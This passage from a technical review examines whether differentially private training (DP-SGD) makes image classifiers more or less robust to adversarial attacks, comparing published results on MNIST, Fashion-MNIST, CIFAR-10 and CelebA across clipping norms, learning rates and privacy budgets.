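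### Cross-sections of the boundary

Tursynbek and colleagues also plotted the decision boundary around individual MNIST images. Each plot is a two-dimensional slice through the 784-dimensional input space, centred on the image. One axis points straight at the boundary, and the other is a random direction perpendicular to the first. The private network's boundaries look more curved in these plots.

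Unlike the Hessian, a cross-section shows where predictions change, so the scale of the logits does not distort it. But each plot covers only one image and one random direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that only a few eigenvalues of the loss Hessian are large. In 784 dimensions, a random direction will usually be almost perpendicular to any given eigenvector, so a cross-section can easily miss the most strongly curved part of the boundary. The plots support the idea that private training changes the boundary's shape, but a few examples cannot establish that the difference is typical.

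### Larger input gradients

A steeper loss could also make a network easier to attack. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, approximate the loss as linear around an image. An L2 attack of radius γ then raises it by about

$$\Delta L\approx\gamma\,\|\nabla_xL\|_2\cos\varphi .$$

In a transfer attack, φ is the angle between the gradients of the source and target networks. The angle is zero when the attacker uses the target's own gradient. With a gradient of length 3 and γ = 0.5, a direct attack raises the loss by about 1.5, while a transfer attack with cos φ = 0.2 raises it by about 0.3.

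Demontis and colleagues trained a small neural network on handwritten 8s and 9s with different amounts of weight decay, which penalises large weights. More weight decay led to smaller input gradients and fewer errors under attack. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) reports that, for a network trained on photographs of faces, adversarial examples tended to transfer better when they had larger input gradients on the target network. That result compares different inputs to one network, so it does not show that networks with larger gradients are easier to fool.

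If private networks have larger input gradients, this argument could help explain why Boenisch and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred better from non-private to private networks than in the other direction. But Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes across learning algorithms. For example, a linear classifier with larger gradients than a neural network is not necessarily more vulnerable. The same caution seems sensible when comparing SGD with DP-SGD, since a larger increase in the loss causes an error only if it closes the logit gap.

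### Certified radii under DP-SGD

Wu and colleagues measured the certified robustness of networks trained with and without differential privacy. They trained four-layer convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned a small vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. All private networks had ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The table shows the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a certified L2 radius of at least 0.25. The standard deviation of the smoothing noise is s.

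| Dataset | s | Non-private | DP-SGD | DP-SGD with noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 83.6% | 88.3% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 31.8% | 50.0% | 94.7% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 10.7% | 10.4% | 85.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 55.5% | 53.2% | 75.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 | 34.9% | 29.8% | 73.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.0 | 21.2% | 13.5% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 9.5% | 3.3% | 41.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 9.7% | 9.8% | 35.5% |
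| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 9.7% | 5.9% | 25.4% |

DP-SGD alone gave better certificates than non-private training on MNIST at s = 0.25 and 0.5, but worse ones on Fashion-MNIST at every noise level. Wu and colleagues conclude that private training does not always reduce certified robustness. Results near 10% are weak evidence about either kind of training, because a smoothed classifier that gave every image the same label would also be right about 10% of the time.

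The better MNIST certificates are compatible with the shorter distances that Tursynbek and colleagues estimated. At s = 0.5, the noise added to an MNIST image has a length of about 14, many times the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A network can recognise digits well under heavy random noise and still have an adversarial example nearby in one direction.

The certificates contain some information about the boundary's shape. When the smoothing noise s rose from 0.25 to 0.5, the average certified radius on MNIST fell from 0.581 to 0.308 for the non-private network and from 0.606 to 0.344 for the private one. The radius would hardly change if the boundary around each image were a single flat surface, so around many images the boundary either bends or has several parts close by. The proportional fall was slightly smaller for the private network, so these figures are not evidence that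 its boundary was less flat at this large scale.

### What noisy training images changed

Adding noisy copies of each training image, while keeping the same privacy guarantee, improved certified accuracy far more than switching between private and non-private training did. With s = 0.25, clean accuracy stayed at 98.1% on MNIST and fell from 85.9% to 84.8% on Fashion-MNIST and from 89.7% to 87.6% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial copies gave similar certificates to random ones but take much longer to compute.

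The certified radii may even be underestimates for some of these networks. On MNIST with s = 0.5, the most common radius was about 1.6, which is also the largest the procedure can certify with 10,000 noisy copies per image and a 0.1% chance of error, even if every copy receives the same label.

These results suggest that networks trained with plain DP-SGD have weak certificates mostly because they were not trained on noisy images. The results do not show whether private training still weakens certificates when networks are trained on noisy images, because the comparison includes no non-private network trained that way.

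### Differences between images

Wu and colleagues also measured the length of the loss gradient, the Hessian eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, and the local Lipschitz constant at individual test images. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio, within a small region, of the change in a layer's output to the change in the image. They measured it at the layer before the logits and used PGD to search for the largest ratio.

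On MNIST, the gradient lengths formed one peak for the non-private network and two for the private network. Most of the private network's gradients were much smaller than was typical for the non-private network, but some images had very large ones. Averages can hide this pattern, which resembles the Boundary Attack results, where private networks with C = 1 had more very easy targets and more hard ones than non-private networks.

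Wu and colleagues suggest that clipping is responsible because it reduces the influence of rare and difficult examples, which leaves the network with large gradients on similar test images. In support of this, a clipping method that gives more weight to hard examples produced a distribution slightly closer to the non-private network's. Large logits are another possible explanation, since they shrink the loss gradient on confident, correct predictions and enlarge it on errors.

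Within each network, images with larger certified radii tended to have smaller gradients, lower curvature and smaller Lipschitz constants. This pattern was less consistent across training methods. One version of private training with noisy copies also penalised differences between the network's predictions for an image and for its copies. This version produced much larger gradients and higher curvature than the others, but its certified accuracy was similar and it resisted FGSM best. Gradient size and loss curvature may therefore be more useful for identifying fragile images within one network than for ranking networks trained in different ways.

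*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) overstates these results. It cites Wu and colleagues for the claim that DP-SGD makes the loss surface less smooth, but their histograms show a rougher surface around some images and a smoother one around many others. The 2026 paper does not itself measure the boundary's distance from the data or its curvature.

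## How much depends on training settings rather than on privacy?

Much of the vulnerability measured in private networks depends on training settings that don't affect the privacy guarantee. When Boenisch and colleagues held the noise multiplier σ at 1.3 and raised the clipping norm C from 1 to 10, ε stayed the same, but the CW distance fell from 1.06 to 0.83 on LeNet and from 1.37 to 0.45 on their custom network.

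The early studies did not separate the effect of training settings from that of privacy. Boenisch and colleagues suggested that the more private a network is, the smaller the change needed to fool it, and illustrated this with adversarial examples from four networks. Two of those networks had identical privacy guarantees because both used σ = 3, although one used C = 1 and the other C = 10.

Recent privacy audits support the theory that C does not affect the privacy guarantee. An audit plants training examples, called canaries, and measures how reliably an attacker can detect them, which gives a lower bound on ε. For training with a claimed ε of 8, *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) reports a lower bound of 6.679 at C = 1 and 6.678 at C = 10. The learning rate also had no substantial effect on the bound.

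Networks with the same ε can differ in what weaker attackers learn from them. *Beyond Membership* (2025) describes audits of image classifiers in which only the final layer was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Canaries that were specially chosen images became less effective as C rose, and the learning rate also affected the results. Two "equally private" networks therefore have the same worst-case guarantee, but a given attack may reveal more from one than from the other.

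### Clipping norm and learning rate as one step size

The clipping norm C and the learning rate η are partly interchangeable. When every gradient is longer than C, the whole update, including its noise, is proportional to ηC, the effective step size.

Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Clipping*, use this fact to remove C from DP-SGD. Their method rescales every gradient to a length of just under 1, including the short ones that ordinary clipping would leave alone:

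$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_2+r}+\sigma z\right),$$

where z is standard Gaussian noise and r is a small constant, 0.01 by default. No rescaled gradient can be longer than 1, so the privacy guarantee is the same as for ordinary clipping with the same σ.

In the earlier example with gradients (3, 4) and (−0.5, 0), clipping at C = 1 gave a sum of (0.1, 0.8). Automatic clipping gives about (−0.38, 0.80) because it lengthens the second gradient from 0.5 to 0.98. This moves the first weight in the opposite direction from SGD.

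Bu and colleagues prove that, in automatic DP-SGD, training with clipping norm C and learning rate η is equivalent to training with clipping norm 1 and learning rate ηC, if weight decay is divided by C. With ordinary clipping, the equivalence is only approximate, because any gradients shorter than C are not rescaled.

Adaptive optimisers, such as Adam and RMSprop, behave differently because they divide each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. If $\hat g$ is the private gradient at C = 1 and $\hat v$ is its running average square, the update is

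$$\eta\,\frac{C\hat g}{\sqrt{C^2\hat v}}=\eta\,\frac{\hat g}{\sqrt{\hat v}},$$

so C cancels out. Only the learning rate is left to tune.

Rescaling all gradients to the same length (r = 0) can make the gradients of two classes in logistic regression cancel over a range of weights, which Bu and colleagues call the lazy region. Training then stops even though the loss could still fall. Bu and Zhang relied on the same kind of cancellation when they argued that clipping can hold a linear classifier at a robust decision boundary. A positive r lets longer gradients keep slightly more influence, so the gradients no longer cancel across that range.

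*Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) describes a later variant, DP-PSAC, that lengthens very short gradients less than automatic clipping does. With r = 0.01, automatic clipping makes the shortest gradients almost 100 times as long, while DP-PSAC at C = 1 leaves their length almost unchanged. The effect of these variants on robustness appears to be untested.

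Boenisch and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.05 throughout, so their results for different clipping norms C may partly reflect changes in the effective step size. If all gradients were longer than 10, raising C from 1 to 10 was equivalent to raising the learning rate to 0.5. If all gradients were shorter than 1, the same change multiplied the noise by ten without changing the gradient's contribution to the update. Without noise, raising C barely changed the CW distance on either architecture, so larger steps were probably harmful because they also enlarged the noise. Training the C = 10 networks with a learning rate of 0.005 would test this.

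Such a change may not show up in clean accuracy. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that MNIST accuracy stayed between 94.1% and 94.8% as the clipping norm C rose from 0.25 to 2, with ε = 8.33 and the same learning-rate schedule throughout. C can affect clean accuracy much more on larger tasks. In an ImageNet experiment that Bu and colleagues reproduced, doubling C from its best value lowered accuracy from 45% to 31%, and quadrupling it lowered accuracy to 0.1%.

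### Tuning a private linear layer

The most detailed evidence on training settings comes from Bu and Zhang's 2023 paper, *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*. In their main experiments, they froze the weights of SimCLR, an image network pre-trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, and trained only a final linear layer on CIFAR-10, with and without differential privacy.

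One experiment varied the learning rate and kept everything else the same. The private runs had ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵ and used automatic clipping with r = 0, so every gradient had a length of exactly 1. The attack was PGD with 20 steps and an L∞ radius of 2/255.

| Private learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Non-private learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
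| 1/512 | 83.42% | 73.40% | 1/32 | 94.23% | 79.32% |
| 1/256 | 84.36% | 75.45% | 1/16 | 94.31% | 79.57% |
| 1/128 | 87.33% | 78.92% | 1/8 | 94.38% | 74.18% |
| 1/64 | 89.45% | 81.03% | 1/4 | 94.46% | 66.20% |
| 1/32 | 90.76% | 80.96% | 1/2 | 94.60% | 55.87% |
| 1/16 | 91.76% | 78.87% | 1 | 94.39% | 46.00% |
| 1/8 | 92.50% | 72.77% | 2 | 94.21% | 41.75% |
| 1/4 | 92.54% | 58.29% | 4 | 93.84% | 45.21% |
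| 1/2 | 92.70% | 26.97% | 8 | 93.77% | 46.55% |

Private networks with the same privacy guarantee ranged from 27% to 81% in robust accuracy, depending on their training settings. The best private network reached 81.03%, slightly higher than the best non-private network at 79.57%. But when the learning rate for each network was chosen to maximize clean accuracy, robust accuracy was 26.97% for the private network and 55.87% for the non-private one.

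Someone tuning the private network for clean accuracy alone could easily choose a learning rate that makes it much less robust. Raising the learning rate from 1/8 to 1/2 improves clean accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, or 20 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, but lowers robust accuracy by almost 46 points.

A high learning rate also hurts robustness without privacy. Raising it 32-fold, from 1/16 to 2, lowered the non-private network's robust accuracy by 38 points. The same relative increase, from 1/64 to 1/2, lowered the private network's by 54 points. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the learning rate, perhaps because larger steps let the linear layer rely on weak features that an attacker can easily disturb. The two learning-rate scales are not directly comparable, though, because the private gradients all have the same length.

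The private network's lead of 1.5 points is small, and the table shows only one result per setting, but the lead is unlikely to be due to one lucky run. Two other experiments in the same paper, with similar settings, gave the private network 81.04% and 81.05% and the non-private one 79.59% and 79.79%. The private networks in these experiments had slightly different clean accuracies, so they were probably separate training runs.

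### Tuning for robustness or for accuracy

Bu and Zhang also compared three ways of choosing the settings at several privacy budgets. They took accuracy-tuned settings from Tramèr and Boneh's earlier study of private training. They found robustness-tuned settings by searching for the highest robust accuracy at a radius of 2/255. The third group used adversarial training at that radius. All results below are for 20-step PGD with an L∞ radius.

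| Settings | Network | Clean accuracy | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for robustness | ε = 2 | 89.69% | 81.05% | 68.85% | 39.63% |
| | ε = 4 | 90.91% | 82.53% | 70.21% | 38.39% |
| | ε = 8 | 91.22% | 83.02% | 71.08% | 39.28% |
| | Non-private | 94.29% | 79.79% | 53.56% | 8.14% |
| Tuned for accuracy | ε = 2 | 92.87% | 33.21% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| | ε = 4 | 93.41% | 57.80% | 9.69% | 0.00% |
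| | ε = 8 | 93.64% | 68.90% | 28.09% | 0.01% |
| | Non-private | 94.55% | 59.56% | 15.99% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | ε = 2 | 90.46% | 83.83% | 75.56% | 53.61% |
| | ε = 4 | 91.12% | 85.28% | 77.73% | 56.90% |
| | ε = 8 | 91.70% | 86.12% | 78.62% | 57.84% |
| | Non-private | 93.42% | 89.07% | 83.07% | 66.99% |

The choice of settings reverses the ranking of the private and non-private networks. With settings tuned for robustness, the ε = 2 network scores 68.85% at 4/255, compared with 53.56% for the non-private one. With settings tuned for accuracy, the ε = 2 network scores lower than the non-private one, with 33.21% compared with 59.56% at 2/255, and 0.16% compared with 15.99% at 4/255.

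Bu and Zhang conclude that private training does not by itself worsen robustness, and they suggest that poorly chosen settings may explain the earlier findings. Their results for networks tuned for accuracy support only part of this conclusion. At a perturbation size of 2/255, robust accuracy rose from 33.21% at ε = 2 to 57.80% at ε = 4 and 68.90% at ε = 8. The networks shared the same clipping norm, learning rate, momentum and batch size. Assuming they also trained for equally long, the main difference was the amount of noise, so a stricter privacy budget made the network easier to fool.

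With robustness-tuned settings, the same change in ε made only a two-point difference. The effective step size, ηC, can explain why. It was 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 for the accuracy-tuned networks. For the robustness-tuned ones, it was about 0.03 at ε = 4 and ε = 8, and probably about 0.016 at ε = 2. Smaller steps let less noise build up in the weights, so the amount of noise per step matters less.

The value for ε = 2 is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives two different settings for what appears to be the same network. One is η = 4 with C = 0.0625, so ηC = 0.25. The other is η = 0.0625 with C = 0.25, so ηC = 1/64. In the learning-rate experiment, a step of 0.25 led to 58% robust accuracy and a step of 1/64 to 81%. The second setting is therefore almost certainly correct, and anyone repeating the experiment with the first would probably get a fragile network.

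At ε = 8, the accuracy-tuned private network was more robust than the non-private one, but this depends on which accuracy-tuned settings are used. Bu and Zhang also ran their own search for the most accurate network at each privacy budget and attacked those networks at 4/255. The private networks kept 1.6%, 5.3% and 4.3% accuracy at ε = 2, 4 and 8, compared with 12.0% for the non-private network. At ε = 8, changing from η = 4 and C = 0.1 to η = 0.5 and C = 1 lowered robust accuracy from 28% to 4%. The clean accuracies printed for the private networks in this experiment are identical to those in another table with different settings, so one of the tables may contain a copying error.

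Adversarial training removes the private networks' advantage under L∞ attacks. The non-private network is then more robust at every radius in the table and also has higher clean accuracy. Adding privacy noise would not help someone here who needs robustness but not privacy.

Private training compares more favourably under L2 attacks. At an L2 radius of 0.5, the robustness-tuned ε = 2 network had 71.99% robust accuracy, compared with 63.32% for the robustness-tuned non-private network and 71.22% for a non-private network trained adversarially at a radius of 0.25. At a radius of 1, the private network led the adversarially trained one by almost seven percentage points.

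### Could gradient masking explain the robust networks?

Gradient masking probably does not explain the robustness of these private networks. Bu and Zhang attacked the robustness-tuned networks with several methods, using an L∞ radius of 4/255 and an L2 radius of 0.5. These are the resulting accuracies:

| Network | FGSM (L∞) | PGD (L∞) | APGD (L∞) | PGD (L2) | APGD (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
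| ε = 2 | 69.73% | 68.85% | 68.85% | 72.10% | 71.97% |
| ε = 4 | 71.13% | 70.21% | 70.21% | 72.79% | 72.63% |
| ε = 8 | 71.88% | 71.08% | 71.06% | 73.08% | 72.99% |
| Non-private | 56.24% | 53.56% | 53.56% | 63.32% | 62.93% |

PGD is a stronger attack than single-step FGSM, as expected when gradients are useful. Robust accuracy also keeps falling as the perturbation radius grows, reaching 1.2% at 16/255 for the ε = 2 network. There is no plateau like the one that revealed gradient masking in the networks of Boenisch and colleagues.

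The APGD results also make it less likely that a poor choice of step size distorted the PGD results. The appendix lists a PGD step size of 0.1, more than six times the radius of 4/255. If this is an absolute distance, each step would move every pixel with a nonzero gradient to the edge of the permitted range, and the attack could not search the points in between. APGD adjusts its own step size, and its results are almost the same as PGD's.

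However, Bu and Zhang did not report some important attacks, including CW, transfer attacks, and any attack that works without gradients, such as the Boundary Attack or Square Attack. They describe APGD as an ensemble, but it is a single method within the AutoAttack ensemble. They also don't state which loss APGD used. If it was cross-entropy, saturated probabilities could have weakened every attack in the table.

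Saturation seems more likely at high learning rates, which tend to produce larger weights and logits. This might explain why the non-private network's robust accuracy rose from 41.75% to 46.55% when the learning rate went from 2 to 8. The robust private networks used very small steps, so their logits were probably fairly small.

Three accuracy-tuned private networks kept between 8.9% and 9.7% accuracy under PGD with an L2 radius of 1, while the accuracy-tuned non-private network fell to about 1%. A network that assigned the same class to almost every altered image would still be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, so PGD may have failed on most images of one class. If so, these private networks are even more fragile than they look, and their accuracy here would not help to explain the robustness of the others.

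### Training whole networks on small images

Bu and Zhang compare two linear classifiers that use the same fixed public features. The attacker's change passes first through the pre-trained network, which private training does not alter. A robust linear layer on top of these features therefore does not show that DP-SGD can train a robust network.

They also trained complete convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, apparently without pre-training. The settings again came from Tramèr and Boneh, who chose them for clean accuracy.

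| Network | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD at 16/255 | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, PGD at 4/255 | Fashion-MNIST, APGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2 | 98.01% | 77.67% | 85.95% | 69.71% | 67.13% |
| ε = 4 | 98.32% | 80.28% | 86.60% | 72.69% | 70.84% |
| ε = 8 | 98.50% | 85.82% | 86.74% | 74.74% | 73.71% |
| Non-private | 99.24% | 82.06% | 89.75% | 64.44% | 53.41% |

On MNIST, the private network was less robust than the non-private one at ε = 2 and ε = 4 and more robust at ε = 8. On Fashion-MNIST, it was more robust at every privacy budget, even though nobody had tuned it for robustness. Fixed public features cannot explain this result, so it is some of the best evidence that DP-SGD can produce robust networks. Robustness rose with ε on both datasets, as it did for the accuracy-tuned linear layers.

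One weakness of the Fashion-MNIST comparison is that the non-private network was not tuned separately. It used the private network's settings, except for a learning rate ten times lower, which matches the product ηC. A learning rate chosen for ordinary training might have made it more robust, as it did for the linear layers.

The attacks may also have been too weak. APGD lowered the non-private network's accuracy by 11 points more than PGD did, so PGD had missed many adversarial examples. The difference was only one to three points for the private networks, but they may still be vulnerable to untried attacks.

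On CIFAR-10, results for complete networks look much worse. The convolutional network that Xu and Chen trained at ε = 3 kept only 3% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. Bu and Zhang's linear layer tuned for robustness kept 69% at the same radius, with a stricter privacy budget of ε = 2. But their linear layer tuned for accuracy kept only 0.16%, so good public features are not enough if the step size is too large. Bu and Zhang also plotted results for a CIFAR-10 network without pre-training, but did not tabulate its robust accuracy.

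### Training whole networks on photographs of faces

Bu and Zhang's largest experiment used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of faces. The task was to tell whether the person in each photograph was smiling. They started with a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, both pre-trained on ImageNet, and trained all the layers for five epochs using RMSprop. They did not search carefully for settings that would make these networks robust.

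| Network | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD at 2/255 | Transformer, clean | Transformer, PGD at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2 | 80.10% | 1.26% | 92.30% | 1.42% |
| ε = 4 | 85.10% | 0.47% | 92.33% | 2.02% |
| ε = 8 | 88.48% | 1.03% | 92.09% | 10.35% |
| Non-private | 91.91% | 1.19% | 92.87% | 0.08% |

At an attack radius of 4/255, every network had an accuracy of 0.01% or less. Bu and Zhang conclude that the private networks are almost as robust as the non-private ones, if not more so. This matches the results but is not very informative, because the attack fooled every network on nearly every image. A smaller radius might have revealed a difference.

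The L2 attack was weaker, and the non-private ResNet-18 withstood it better than the private networks did. Under APGD with an L2 radius of 0.25, its robust accuracy was 66%, compared with 46%, 56% and 57% for the private networks at ε = 2, 4 and 8. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the gap, because the private networks also kept a smaller share of their clean accuracy (58% to 66%, compared with 72%).

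The CelebA experiment differs from the CIFAR-10 one in several ways, including the images, the number of trained layers and the optimiser. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2024) report in *Is Your Neural Network at Risk?* that networks trained with SGD are much more robust to changes in the input than those trained with adaptive methods. The optimiser, as well as the training of all layers, may therefore have contributed to the fragility of the CelebA networks.

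Public pre-training also helps less when the private data look different from the public data. Xu and Chen pre-trained networks on upright images and fine-tuned them privately on rotated ones. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 was 91% without rotation, 66% at 22.5° and 37% at 67.5°. They did not attack these networks, but the drop is a reason for caution about results on CIFAR-10, because its everyday objects resemble many of those in ImageNet.

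### Is private training Pareto optimal?

Bu and Zhang claim that private networks can be Pareto optimal, meaning that no ordinarily trained network has both higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy. In the learning-rate table, two of the nine private networks are Pareto optimal, those with learning rates of 1/64 and 1/32. The non-private network with a learning rate of 1/16 beats each of the other seven private networks on both measures. The claim therefore describes what private networks can achieve with careful tuning, not private networks in general.

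It also applies only to ordinary training. The non-private network with adversarial training had 93.42% clean accuracy and 83.07% robust accuracy at 4/255, both higher than those of all three robustness-tuned private networks. Bu and Zhang acknowledge that adversarial training might go beyond the limits they found.

Even the comparison with ordinarily trained networks may be unequal. In the learning-rate table, the private networks gained robustness but lost clean accuracy, which ranged from 83% to 93%, while no non-private network fell below 93.7%. A non-private network stopped early, or trained with a much lower learning rate, might also have become more robust as its clean accuracy fell. Bu and Zhang partly addressed this by plotting the networks at different stages of training at ε = 8, and again found no ordinary network that beat all the private ones.

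The large lead at 4/255 has a similar problem. Bu and Zhang chose the settings at 2/255, where the robustness-tuned ε = 2 network led by only about one point. The best non-private learning rate at 4/255 might be lower than the one they used. They also searched over both C and η for the private networks but only η for the non-private ones, which gave private training more chances to do well.

A network trained with clipping but no noise would help identify the cause. If it were as robust as the private networks, the cause would be clipping and small steps. Noise might even reduce robustness slightly, since robustness rose a little with ε in the robustness-tuned networks.

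### The privacy cost of tuning

Tuning also uses private data. If a developer trains nine networks on the same records and keeps the best one, the choice can reveal something about those records. The simplest way to account for this is to add the ε of all the runs, which gives a total of 18 for nine runs at ε = 2. Better accounting can give a smaller total, but an ε of 2 describes only the final training run.

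Bu and colleagues observe in *Automatic Clipping* that most experimental studies do not tune their settings privately. Demelius and colleagues (2025) stress in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* that any tuning leaks additional information. Comparing private networks with the same ε still helps us understand robustness, but a deployed network would need a privacy guarantee that also covers the tuning.

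Automatic clipping shortens the search by removing one setting from it. A developer could also choose the learning rate on a similar public dataset, which uses none of the privacy budget. On CIFAR-10, the same robustness-tuned settings seem to have worked for both L2 and L∞ attacks, so the choice may not depend heavily on the attack. It is less clear whether these settings carry over to other datasets.

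### Later work

Research since 2023 has done little to settle the disagreement. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) states that networks trained with DP-SGD tend to be less robust, and attributes this to clipping and noise, which slow convergence and make decision boundaries less smooth. Slow convergence alone is not a convincing explanation, because in Bu and Zhang's learning-rate experiment the most robust private network was trained with small steps, and its clean accuracy could still have improved, while the fragile ones were trained with large steps.

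Xu and Chen (2026) cite an earlier version of Bu and Zhang's work as a study of linear classifiers. They tried various learning rates in their own experiments but did not report how robust accuracy varied with them, so their results do not show how much of the fragility better settings could have removed. No one appears to have published an independent replication of Bu and Zhang's CIFAR-10 result or a test of their robust private networks using a gradient-free attack.
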